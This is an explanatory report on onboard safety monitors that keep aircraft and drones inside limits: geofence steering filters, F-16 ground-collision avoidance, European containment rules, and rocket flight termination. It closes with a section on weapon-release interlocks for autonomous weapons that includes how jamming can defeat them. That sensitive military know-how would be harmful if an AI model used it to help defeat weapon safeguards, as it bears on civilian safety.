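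Safeguard's coverage would also need a wind limit, which would be 15 knots with the 2020 landing buffer. The operator would have to keep the drone on the ground in stronger wind and land it if the wind rose above the limit during flight.

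## Can a monitor steer an aircraft away instead of ending the flight?

Safeguard ends a flight by bringing the aircraft down, which is not acceptable with people aboard or beneath it. A monitor can instead steer the aircraft away from the limit. Since 2014, US F-16s have carried a system that does this to avoid hitting the ground. Unlike Safeguard, a monitor that steers needs an accurate model of how the aircraft will respond and flight controls that still work.

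### Switching and filtering

A switching monitor gives full control to a backup controller near a limit, as in Simplex. A filtering monitor checks every command and changes it only as much as safety requires. If a drone is moving towards a fence at 6 m/s and along it at 5 m/s, a switching monitor might make it stop and hover, while a filtering monitor might slow its approach to the fence and leave its speed along the fence unchanged.

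*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the trade-off between switching and filtering. Switching can be abrupt, which wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers, but engineers can verify a single backup manoeuvre in advance. Filtering is smoother but generally needs more computing power.

### Working out when to act

With either method, the trigger threshold depends on the aircraft's *safe set*, the conditions from which it can still avoid a breach. For a drone flying straight at a fence a distance d away, with a maximum braking rate a, the highest safe speed is

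v = √(2ad).

With braking of 2 m/s², a drone 16 metres from the fence can fly at up to 8 m/s.

Engineers can calculate the safe set before the flight, so the monitor only has to compare the current speed and distance with it. The calculation is easy for two variables, but a turning jet's path also depends on its roll, pitch, heading and other variables, and the calculation soon becomes impractical as these are added. Engineers can use a smaller set that is easier to calculate, but the monitor will then interrupt some safe flying.

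Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during the flight, repeatedly predicting what would happen if the backup controller took over at that moment. The complex function keeps control as long as the predicted path stays within the limits and ends in a state the aircraft can hold indefinitely, such as a hover or a safe circle. Without the requirement for a safe end state, a path that was clear for ten seconds could lead to a breach in the eleventh.

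A monitor that simulates the aircraft's path can adapt to a new fence without anyone recalculating the safe set, but its errors grow the further ahead it predicts. If the model ignores a steady wind of 5 m/s, the predicted position could be wrong by 10 metres after 2 seconds and by 100 metres after 20. The monitor also checks only separate points along the path. At 200 m/s, points a tenth of a second apart are 20 metres apart, so the monitor could miss a path that crosses the corner of a stay-out region between two points unless it adds a margin.

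### The control barrier function rule

Many filters use a control barrier function, a measure h of the safety margin that is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit. The filter picks the command u that is closest to the desired command u_des and satisfies a condition on how fast the margin changes:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The positive number α (alpha) determines how quickly the margin h may shrink. The maximum allowed rate decreases as h gets smaller and reaches zero at the limit, where h is zero.

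For a drone flying straight at a fence, h can be the distance to the fence. If the drone is closing at speed v, then dh/dt is −v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ αh.

With α = 0.5 per second, a drone 10 metres from the fence may approach it at no more than 5 m/s. The table shows what happens if the autopilot keeps commanding 8 m/s.

| Distance to the fence | Highest closing speed allowed | Speed the filter commands |
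|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 20 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 16 m | 8 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 10 m | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The filter starts to slow the drone 16 metres from the fence. The drone is 5.9 metres away after two seconds and 2.2 metres away after four. In theory it keeps getting closer but never reaches the fence.

This example assumes that the drone can change speed instantly. In reality, a command changes its acceleration first, which has no immediate effect on dh/dt. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, describe one solution, which is to apply the rule a second time, to the new margin αh − v. For the drone, this limits acceleration towards the fence to

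α²h − 2αv.

If the drone is 10 metres from the fence and flying towards it at 2 m/s, it may still accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s². At 5 m/s, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more.

A fixed-wing aircraft also has to roll before it can turn. Molnar and colleagues found that engineers must construct h carefully, or the filter will not use roll. In their simulations, a well-constructed filter kept an aircraft clear of both a geofence and another aircraft.

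The rule's guarantee holds only if the aircraft can carry out the commands. In the example, following the rule from 16 metres requires the drone to brake at 4 m/s². If it can manage only 1.5 m/s², it will reach the fence at 4 m/s. Reducing α to about 0.19 would prevent this, but the drone would start slowing down 43 metres from the fence. A monitor that simulated full braking could wait until 21 metres before slowing the drone. Molnar and colleagues warn that capping the commands at what the aircraft can do loses the formal guarantee. They tuned their filter to keep its commands reasonable in simulation and left a formal treatment of these limits to later work.

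### An independent geofence that steers

Stevens and Atkins, in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, designed a steering geofence for small multirotors. Their module has three modes:

- *Shared control* removes only the part of a command that would take the drone across the fence. If the pilot sends the drone to a point 60 metres east and the fence is at 50 metres, the module changes 60 to 50.
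- *Return to launch* flies the drone back to its starting point, where it hovers until the pilot takes over.
- *Local loiter* moves the drone a short distance back from the fence and then returns control.

Shared control interferes least, but a pilot who doesn't know that the geofence is active may think the drone has stopped responding. Returning to launch is easier to recognise but can waste time and battery power. With local loiter, the drone will repeatedly fly up to the fence and turn back if its autopilot keeps aiming for a point beyond it.

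The module is separate from the autopilot, but its commands still pass through the autopilot's controller to reach the motors, so it cannot steer if that controller fails. Stevens and Atkins considered placing the module after the controller, but it would then have to do the controller's job and send commands as fast as the motors need them. They left automatic landing and a kill switch for later versions.

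The module was tested only in simulation, where it used the same position estimate as the autopilot, so the tests showed that the steering modes worked but did not test the module's independence from the autopilot. In the return-to-launch simulation, the module acted only after the drone had crossed the boundary, so a real system would have to act earlier.

In their later work on boundary layers, Stevens and Atkins calculated how far from the boundary an aircraft must start to steer away. A multirotor needs enough distance to stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft needs its turning radius, which is its speed divided by its turn rate in radians per second. At 20 m/s and 20 degrees per second, the radius is 57 metres. With a 5 m/s wind blowing towards the boundary, their formula gives a distance of 82 metres.

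These distances are much shorter than the 300-metre unpowered glide in the earlier Safeguard example. For this type of aircraft, steering away can take less airspace than ending the flight, and it can also save the aircraft, provided that the control surfaces still work.

### Auto GCAS

The main worked example in F3269 is a system like the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with the pilot as the complex function. Auto GCAS enforces a floor that follows the terrain, so it resembles a geofence.

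Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS took control and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

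Auto GCAS is a switching system that simulates its backup manoeuvre in flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5 g.
2. It compares this path with a stored terrain map, plus a safety buffer.
3. If the path would hit the buffered terrain, it takes control and performs the manoeuvre.
4. It returns control once the aircraft is going to clear the ground.

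The designers ranked its goals as do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions, in that order. Preventing collisions came last because pilots would not accept a system that took control unnecessarily. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false pull-up.

To decide which activations were a nuisance, a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers measured how much longer the aircraft could have continued before a recovery would only just clear the ground. They set the limit at 1.5 seconds, so an activation with less time than that remaining does not count as a nuisance. The student's aircraft was falling at more than 900 feet per second on average, so it would fall more than 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. Pilots can choose smaller buffers for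 low flying, which reduces the protection.

The pilot can turn Auto GCAS off, and it does not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Both features would be unsuitable for a geofence that has to work whatever the operator does. Safeguard instead responds to some faults by ending the flight. The difference makes sense because a pull-up based on faulty data could kill an F-16 pilot who was flying safely, whereas NASA assumes that Safeguard's aircraft can crash without hurting anyone.

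Auto GCAS shows that automatic steering can work on an operational aircraft. But the pilots it protects do not want to hit the ground, so it is not evidence of how well such a system would contain an aircraft that keeps heading back toward the geofence boundary.

### The VISTA F-16 flights

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2024 test of a steering monitor called Guardrails against pilots who were deliberately trying to break its limits. The researchers installed it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 for testing experimental flight software. They worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School and completed 14 test points over five flights.

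Guardrails simulates a level 180-degree turn as its backup manoeuvre and finds the smallest safety margin h along the predicted path. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−β max(0, h)).

The value of λ (lambda) is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 when no margin remains. The constant β (beta) sets how close to the limit the aircraft gets before the backup command takes over. Suppose the pilot asks to roll left at 60 degrees per second, while the backup command is to roll right at 20. With λ = 0.5, the aircraft rolls left at 20. With λ = 0.75, the commands cancel out, and with λ = 0.9 it rolls right at 12.

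Guardrails builds on control barrier functions, which are usually used to find the safe command closest to the requested one. Guardrails blends commands instead, which avoids calculating how a small change in each variable would affect the barrier function h. That calculation is slow for a model as complex as a jet's. However, blending may change the command more than safety requires.

| Limit | Value or form | How Guardrails enforced it |
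|---|---|---|
| Geofence | A straight boundary | Turning away from it |
| Altitude | Floor of 18,700 feet and ceiling of 22,700 feet | Blending in level flight |
| Load on the pilot | 0.2 to 4 g | Capping the command |

In the first geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary and Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to it. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the boundary, and Guardrails kept the aircraft from crossing. Later tests combined the geofence, the altitude floor and the load limits. In one, the pilot turned hard towards the geofence a second time while descending to the floor. Guardrails kept the aircraft out of the restricted airspace and let the pilot pull up from the floor, but capped the commanded load at 4 g. In another test, the pilot repeated such attempts for 10 minutes.

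Enforcing these limits together is harder than enforcing each one alone. A level turn at a bank angle φ puts a load of 1/cos φ on the pilot, so a 4 g limit rules out level turns steeper than about 75 degrees. At an illustrative speed of 200 m/s, the tightest turn has a radius of about 1,050 metres. The load limit therefore determines how far from the fence the turn must begin.

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, although the measured load sometimes exceeded its limits by a fraction of a g. They attribute this to their simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. If the 14 test points were independent attempts with the same chance of failure, the results would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence. The tests also revealed other problems:

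- The aircraft bounced gently up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit.
- Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary near the floor.
- The aircraft sometimes lost speed rapidly, and Guardrails had no limit to prevent this.

The model left out wind. A human flew every test, so the flights did not show how Guardrails would handle an AI pilot. The geofence was a single straight line, whereas inside a small polygon, turning away from one edge could take the aircraft across another. Singletary is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, a company that turns this research into products, so an independent test would be valuable.

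### Which failures remain

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues looked for ways a steering monitor could fail even if its algorithm was correct. They analysed a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft into formation with another. A filter prevents collisions and enforces a geofence, a second monitor checks quantities such as speed and angle of attack, and a safety pilot can take over at any time.

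Their method examines each signal in the system and asks what would happen if it were wrong, missing, badly timed or too long or short. For the signal from the filter to the switch that selects who controls the aircraft, the analysis identified these failures, among others:

| Failure | Proposed protection |
|---|---|
| Position data is wrong | Compare it with earlier data and the aircraft's limits, and alert the safety pilot |
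| Someone enters the fence incorrectly or in the wrong units | Make the units obvious and check that the values are reasonable |
| The aircraft is in a condition the filter was not built for | Design the filter for every condition the second monitor allows |
| The filter makes a calculation error | Duplicate or check the calculation, or have the pilot ready |
| The filter finishes its calculation too late | Require an answer within part of each time step |
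| The filter's command never arrives | Alert the pilot and switch to the pilot's controls |
| No safe command exists | Alert the pilot |
| Someone turns the filter back on when the aircraft is already outside the fence | Check the position and warn the operator first |

Several of these failures, including wrong fence coordinates, would also affect Safeguard. A monitor that steers has a particular problem when no safe command exists. If the aircraft is too close to the fence to turn, or a control surface has jammed, even a perfect filter cannot steer it away, but a monitor that ends the flight may still be able to cut the power.

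Many of the protections rely on the safety pilot, who also has the only independent view of the situation. In the proposed design, the neural network, the filter and the second monitor all get position data from the aircraft's own sensors, so one wrong reading could mislead all three. The pilot can compare the instruments with the view outside. An unmanned aircraft would need another source of position data and another last resort. The planned test was also limited to daylight and good weather, with nobody trying to interfere.

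### Steering first and termination second

On an unmanned aircraft, a separate device such as Safeguard could do part of the safety pilot's job by ending the flight if steering failed, as in NASA's plan to pair it with ICAROUS. In later work, Stevens and Atkins propose a similar backup, an emergency flight planner that takes over if the geofence's steering does not prevent a breach.

The two systems would need compatible settings. In the earlier example of a multirotor flying at 30 metres, Safeguard cuts the power if the drone is less than 2.47 seconds from the fence at its current speed. It therefore allows at most about 4 m/s at 10 metres from the fence. A filter with α = 0.5 allows 5 m/s at that distance, so Safeguard could bring down a drone that the filter was steering correctly.

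Setting α to 0.25 would avoid this. At 10 metres from the fence, the filter would then allow 2.5 m/s, while Safeguard with a ρ of 1.5 would warn only above 2.7 m/s. The operator would need a lower α for higher flights, and would also need extra margin for wind, delays and position errors. The drone would also spend more of its flight at reduced speed, because at 8 m/s it would start slowing 32 metres from the fence instead of 16.

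## Do regulators accept an onboard monitor as proof of containment?

European and British regulators accept an independent flight termination system as one way to meet part of their containment requirements, but the operator must still show that the system is independent and reliable enough. The United States had not finished its rule for long-range drone flights by early December 2026. No regulator appears to have named F3269 as a means of compliance (an accepted way to satisfy a requirement).

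### How SORA divides the ground

In Europe, many drone flights are too risky for the basic rules but do not need a fully certified aircraft. Their operators usually carry out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. JARUS's *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. EASA adopted this edition in September 2025 through its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) and still described it as the latest version in June 2026.

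SORA uses three areas:

- The operational volume is the airspace where the operator intends to fly, plus room to correct mistakes.
- The ground risk buffer surrounds it and gives a drone that leaves the volume somewhere to come down.
- The adjacent ground area lies beyond the buffer, where a fly-away might crash. It extends as far as the drone can fly in 3 minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km.

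The drone must end its flight when it leaves the operational volume. Safeguard's terminate boundary therefore corresponds roughly to the edge of that volume, and its hard boundary to the outer edge of the buffer.

*COR*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) containment requirements, starts with a buffer as wide as the volume is high, so a 30-metre ceiling gives a 30-metre buffer. The multirotor in the earlier example would fit, since it needed about 21 metres at 8 m/s. A fixed-wing aircraft that glides 300 metres would not, and the CAA may ask its operator to calculate the buffer from the glide path or flight tests.

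SORA does not cover drones that carry weapons, munitions or other dangerous goods with hazards of their own. EASA notes that such flights might need extra evidence, for example that the operator can contain the goods.

### Low, medium and high containment

SORA has three levels of containment. The UK version defines them as follows:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single failures that must not take the drone out of the operational volume | Those likely to happen at least once in one drone's life | Same as low | Also those likely to happen several times across all drones of that type |
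| Alternative: rate of leaving the volume | Below 1 in 1,000 flight hours | Same as low | Below 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
| Single failures that must not take the drone beyond the buffer | No requirement | Any | Any |
| Software whose errors could take the drone beyond the buffer | No requirement | Developed to a standard the CAA accepts | Same as medium |

The level depends on the size of the drone, who is nearby and the operation's SAIL, a scale from I to VI. A higher SAIL requires stronger evidence that the operation will stay under control. For a drone up to 3 metres across and slower than 35 m/s, EASA sets these levels, assuming that buildings shelter some of the people in the adjacent area:

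| Surroundings | SAIL I–II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people per km², no crowd above 40,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Fewer than 50,000 people per km², no crowd above 40,000 | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Crowd of 40,000 to 400,000 within 1 km | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Crowd above 400,000 within 1 km | Not allowed under SORA | Not allowed under SORA | Medium | Low |

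A crop-spraying drone of this size would usually need only low containment, even with a small town nearby, but it might need high containment near a football stadium on match day. The containment requirement falls as the SAIL rises because the operator has already shown that a loss of control is unlikely. Conversely, NASA proposed relaxing airworthiness requirements for a well-contained aircraft.

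### What an independent monitor can satisfy

No single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer, and a geofence on the autopilot's processor is unlikely to meet this requirement. This is the strongest reason to add a separate monitor. The UK CAA lists four ways to meet the requirement: an independent flight termination system, a second flight controller that ends the flight in a controlled way, a tether, or a health monitor that acts when a critical function such as navigation fails.

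The requirement also covers external systems such as satellite navigation, so a termination system that relies on the same GPS signals as the autopilot may not meet it. The CAA asks operators to consider outside hazards such as lightning, hail and radio interference, since one of these could disable two devices that share no parts.

A termination system that acts only at the edge of the operational volume does nothing to keep the drone inside it. The operator has to meet that requirement in another way, such as a reliable autopilot. At the high level, the only method the CAA suggests is a tether, although it does not rule out others. An operator could also set Safeguard's hard boundary at the edge of the volume, so that a terminated drone would land before reaching it, but the drone would then have less room to work.

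### The targets in plain terms

Suppose a company's drones fly 50,000 hours a year. At the high-containment limit of 1 departure per 10,000 flight hours, the company would expect five departures a year, and a year with none would be unusual. At the limit for low and medium containment, 1 per 1,000 hours, it would expect 50.

Most of these departures should end in the buffer. If the termination system fails on 1 departure in 100, independently of whatever caused the departure, a drone would fly beyond the buffer about once every 20 years in a fleet with five departures a year, and about once every two years in a fleet with 50.

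Flight hours alone are a slow way to show that a drone meets these targets. An operator would need about 3,000 hours without a departure to show, at 95% confidence, a rate below 1 per 1,000 flight hours, and about 30,000 hours to show a rate below 1 per 10,000. NASA's 2020 Safeguard tests totaled 4 hours. This helps explain why regulators also accept arguments about single failures, which an engineer can check from the design.

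Regulators check some containment claims more closely than others. For low containment, the UK accepts a written explanation of how the system works, with diagrams, but the CAA still assesses it. EASA's SORA training slides describe low assurance as a declaration and medium assurance as a declaration supported by data. An operator's containment claim may therefore have received much less scrutiny than "proof" suggests.

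### EASA's route through flight termination

Before SORA 2.5, EASA called the stricter level "enhanced containment". According to sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (2021), several applicants had asked EASA to verify designs for enhanced containment. EASA responded with a standard method based on flight termination. The final text, dated 5 May 2022, also appears in UK CAA's *Means of Compliance with Special Condition SC Light UAS Medium Risk 01* (2022).

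An applicant who follows the method can declare compliance without a design verification report from EASA, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA publishes “simplified enhanced containment” drone provisions* reported. An applicant who chooses another design still needs the report, according to sUAS News' *EASA publishes AMC for “enhanced containment” provisions* (2022). This gives manufacturers a reason to choose termination over a monitor that steers the drone away.

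During consultation, an industry group objected that the draft included a limit of 1 departure per 10,000 flight hours that was not in the rules. EASA replied that it had designed the method to credit the termination system with a failure probability of 1 in 100 per flight hour, and changed the text accordingly. If the device works at the start of a one-hour flight, the chance that it has failed by the time the drone needs it is then at most about 1%. That reliability is modest by aviation standards, and it gives strong protection only if the drone seldom needs terminating and failures of the device are independent of the failures that make termination necessary.

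EASA had not fully updated this route for the new SORA levels by November 2025. Its *Formulation of means of compliance to SpecialCondition Light UAS* listed the 2022 method as adopted for the older edition of SORA, but it listed the methods for low and medium containment under SORA 2.5 as "ongoing" and gave none for high containment. CEN's *Means to terminate flight, requirements, and verification* (2026), a European standard for termination systems, was also unfinished, and went to a formal vote in April 2026.

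### Has any regulator named F3269?

ASTM hoped that regulators would accept F3269. In the first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), it envisioned that applicants would use the standard as a means of compliance. In the second edition (2021), it acknowledged that no accepted formal guidance yet existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions.

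EASA's November 2025 list of recognised standards for light drones does not include F3269, and the UK containment requirements do not mention it. EASA does not object to ASTM standards in general, since its *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2024) refers to another one, F3309. The project behind EASA's *SHEPHERD D4.3 Final Report* assessed whether existing standards suited SORA's requirements, including containment, but such an assessment does not make a standard a means of compliance.

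An employee of the US regulator, the FAA, co-wrote the paper in which Nagarajan and colleagues described the revision of F3269. This shows that the FAA took part in the work, but it did not commit the agency to accepting the result. An applicant can still propose F3269 for a particular aircraft and try to persuade the FAA to accept it.

Regulators have difficulty accepting an onboard monitor as proof of containment, perhaps partly because ASTM F3269 is so general. The standard sets no failure rate, so a regulator that wants fewer than 1 departure in 10,000 flight hours would have to set that limit itself and decide what evidence is enough.

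### The unfinished US rule

The FAA's planned Part 108 would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House regulatory review since 10 July. The legal deadline was 7 December, 16 months after the FAA published its proposal.

The recent public dispute has centred on collisions with other aircraft. Under the proposal, some piloted aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comment on this issue in January 2026, and the US Government Accountability Office later reported gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance. A geofence would not help prevent these collisions, because both aircraft may be where they are allowed to be.

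ASTM's *Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software Used in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) is meant to serve as a means of compliance with some of the rule's software requirements, but the FAA would still have to accept it.

### Rockets that destroy themselves

Space launch relies on onboard termination far more heavily. For decades, a safety officer on the ground tracked each rocket and could send a radio command to destroy it. Many US rockets now carry an autonomous flight termination system with its own navigation sensors and computers, which apply rules that engineers load before launch. If the rocket breaks a rule, for example by heading towards a town, the system fires explosive charges or shuts down the engines. Like Safeguard, it needs no radio link and is not controlled by the guidance computer.

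The FAA's launch rules, known as Part 450, require the onboard part of such a system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence when a failed launch could do the most harm. By the earlier calculation, demonstrating this through tests alone would take 2,995 successes in a row. Launch companies can't destroy that many rockets, so they rely on duplicate parts, analysis and repeated tests of individual components.

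The first flight of SpaceX's full Starship rocket, on 20 April 2023, exposed a weakness in this approach. The rocket lost engines, then steering, and began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico. The termination system detected the problem, and SpaceX says all its detonators fired as expected. But its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the rocket stayed in one piece for about another 40 seconds. An object moving at 300 m/s travels 12 km in that time.

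In F3269's terms, the safety monitor worked, but the recovery function did not have the effect its designers predicted. The system would have passed a test that ended when the detonators fired. The Safeguard flights had a similar limit, since they tested only the terminate signal. SpaceX had to strengthen and requalify the system, and the FAA did not allow another launch until the company had made the changes the licence required.

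### Why DJI stopped enforcing no-fly zones

For more than ten years, DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used software to stop many of its drones from taking off or flying in places such as airports. In January 2025, the company replaced these no-fly zones in the United States with dismissible warnings based on FAA maps. It had made a similar change in much of Europe the year before.

DJI said the change followed the principle that the operator is responsible for flying legally, which the FAA also supports. The FAA has never required drone makers to install geofences. It does require most drones to broadcast their identity and position, and DJI argued that these broadcasts let authorities enforce the rules themselves. The old system had also blocked some people with permission to fly, including emergency crews, until DJI unlocked their drones.

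Brendan Schulman, formerly DJI's head of policy, objected that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He was most concerned about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. His objection is strong because a built-in geofence is most likely to stop these pilots, while someone determined to break the rules can modify the software or use another drone. An identity broadcast can help the police find a pilot, but perhaps only after a collision. It is hard to estimate how many accidents DJI's geofence prevented, because there are no accident reports for flights that never took off.

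DJI's change made its product consistent with the law and with the US investigators' earlier description of its geofence as advisory. European rules also use the term "geo-awareness", which EASA defines as a function that alerts pilots to a possible breach so that they can prevent it.

The launch company, by contrast, must prove that its termination system works before the FAA will license the flight. A drone operator who relies on a termination system under SORA has a similar duty, even if the manufacturer supplies most of the evidence. Removing the device would invalidate the operator's case for the flight. DJI had no such duty in the United States, so it could withdraw its geofence with a software update.

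## Which limits on weapon use could an onboard monitor enforce?

An onboard monitor could limit where, when, from what height and how many times an aircraft releases a weapon, because it can measure all four. Its main recovery function would be a release inhibit, an interlock that blocks a weapon's arming or release unless stated conditions hold. Governments and humanitarian organisations have proposed limits on area and time but have mostly not specified how a weapon should enforce them.

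### The limits in US policy and the UN talks

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires testing, training and procedures to give sufficient confidence that both kinds complete their engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" that is "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

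The clause sets no maximum area or duration and specifies no failure rate. It also doesn't require a separate monitor, so a manufacturer could put the check in the weapon's own targeting software, where a single fault could make both the targeting and the check fail. For most new autonomous weapons, senior officials must verify before formal development that the design meets the clause, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review for urgent military need.

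The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the president told the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have been public by early December. The president's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not mention limits on area or time.

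In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended limits on the "duration, geographical scope and scale of use", on targets, and on the situations in which forces use such weapons. A UN group of government experts also said in its 2023 report that states should limit duration, geographical scope and scale when necessary.

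These recommendations are not yet binding. The experts meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In September 2026 the experts agreed on basic elements for a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. At the treaty's review conference in Geneva that November, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

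The conference settled on a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Agreed limits on area or time are therefore unlikely before 2028 and might still be voluntary.

### What a monitor can measure

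A monitor can check "duration" against a clock and "geographical scope" against a polygon. It can only partly check "scale", because it can count releases but not measure the destruction they cause. The table shows one way to turn the measurable limits into a design, using F3269's terms.

| Limit | Sensor | Trigger threshold | Recovery function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area where weapons may land | Independent position and velocity sensors | Weapon effects could reach the boundary | Release inhibit |
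| Area where the aircraft may fly | Same | Aircraft is about to run out of room to turn or fall | Return, then termination as a last resort |
| Time | Independent clock | Too little time remains for the weapon to land | Release inhibit, then return |
| Altitude | Altimeter, with a terrain map or radar for height above ground | Height is outside the permitted range, plus a margin for error | Release inhibit |
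| Number of releases | Counter on the release circuit and a switch on each weapon rack | The permitted number has been reached | Release inhibit, then return |

Time is the easiest of these limits to enforce. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts in a million drifts by about 0.7 seconds in ten hours, and once it is running, an enemy cannot jam it by radio. The clock should count from take-off without GPS corrections, because a false GPS signal could set it to the wrong time.

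The monitor must act slightly before the deadline. Suppose an attack must end by 14:30 and a bomb takes 4.5 seconds to fall. With a delay of 0.2 seconds in the release mechanism, the last permissible release is at 14:29:55. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, would have to begin a 20-second dive by 14:29:40.

A time limit is useful because an operator's knowledge of the area goes out of date. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers 2.5 km in half an hour, so a road that was empty at 14:00 may have people on it at 14:30. A short time limit reduces this risk, but the monitor cannot detect whether the road is empty.

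A minimum release height might give a bomb enough time to arm after it falls clear of the aircraft, while a maximum could limit how far it travels before landing. If these limits refer to height above ground, the monitor needs radar or a reliable terrain map, because an altimeter that uses air pressure gives height above sea level. An aircraft whose altimeter reads 100 metres over a 60-metre hill is only 40 metres above the ground.

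A monitor that limits the number of releases can count either release commands or bombs that have left the rack. If it counts commands, a bomb that sticks to the rack uses up part of the allowance, but if it counts only bombs that have left, a faulty switch could make it undercount and let the aircraft drop too many. The cautious choice is to use the higher count.

A limit on the total for several aircraft is harder to enforce. If 20 drones each have a limit of two bombs, together they could drop 40. To keep the total to ten without radio contact, the commander would have to divide the allowance before take-off, perhaps by giving ten drones one release each and the rest none. Each monitor then works independently, but a drone that finds no target cannot pass its allowance to another.

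The effect of an area limit also depends on who sets it. Outlook India, relaying a New York Times investigation, describes a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. Operators reportedly directed the drone to the gas station, and its software then chose a target there. A monitor loaded with the operators' own area would have allowed the strike. A stay-out region around the gas station could have blocked it, but someone would have had to load that region and prevent the operators from removing it.

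### How a release inhibit would work

In the simplest design, the release circuit has two switches in series, so the bomb can fall only if both are closed. The pilot or the aircraft's weapon computer closes one to command a release. The monitor keeps the other closed only while all the limits are satisfied.

The monitor's switch should be open by default, like Safeguard's output lines, which start in the violation state. If the monitor has lost power, has no boundaries or cannot determine its position, the circuit stays open and the bomb stays on the rack. Any other circuit through which the weapon computer could release the bomb, such as an emergency circuit, needs an interlock too.

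A switch can also fail by sticking closed. If each monitor switch does this on one flight in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two switches in series would both stick closed on one flight in a million. But a second switch makes it more likely that a permitted release will be blocked, because either switch can stick open. If each sticks open on one flight in 1,000, the pair will block permitted releases on about two flights in 1,000.

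Blocking weapon release is a much less drastic recovery function than cutting the motors, because the aircraft keeps flying and can try again. If the monitor makes ten checks a second, a single false alarm blocks release for only a tenth of a second, usually when nobody is trying to release a weapon.

A release inhibit can stop a weapon only before it leaves the aircraft. An unguided bomb has no recovery function once it is falling, so in F3269's terms the monitor's coverage ends at release. A second monitor inside the bomb could extend that coverage slightly by blocking arming. If the bomb arms 2 seconds after release, this monitor would have those 2 seconds to act. It would need its own position data or a link to the aircraft.

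A loitering munition does not release a separate weapon, so the monitor would have to control the start of the dive and the arming of the warhead. It could also command the munition to pull up if there were enough height left. At 50 m/s, with a turning acceleration of 20 m/s², pulling out of a vertical dive takes 125 metres of height, or 135 metres with a 0.2-second delay. Below that height, the monitor could only keep the warhead unarmed. An unarmed 10-kilogram munition would still hit at that speed with about as much energy as a 1-tonne car at 18 km/h.

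#### The jamming problem

An enemy can exploit a monitor that is able to block a weapon. If the monitor withholds release whenever it loses satellite navigation, a cheap jammer can stop an attack. The Department of Defense lists jamming and false signals among the causes of weapon failure and requires weapons to work against enemies who adapt. Its directive also says that reducing failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

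The White House memorandum adds to this pressure by directing agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that US forces depend on. The military could still set limits for its own weapons, but manufacturer-installed boundaries that the military could not change might conflict with the policy.

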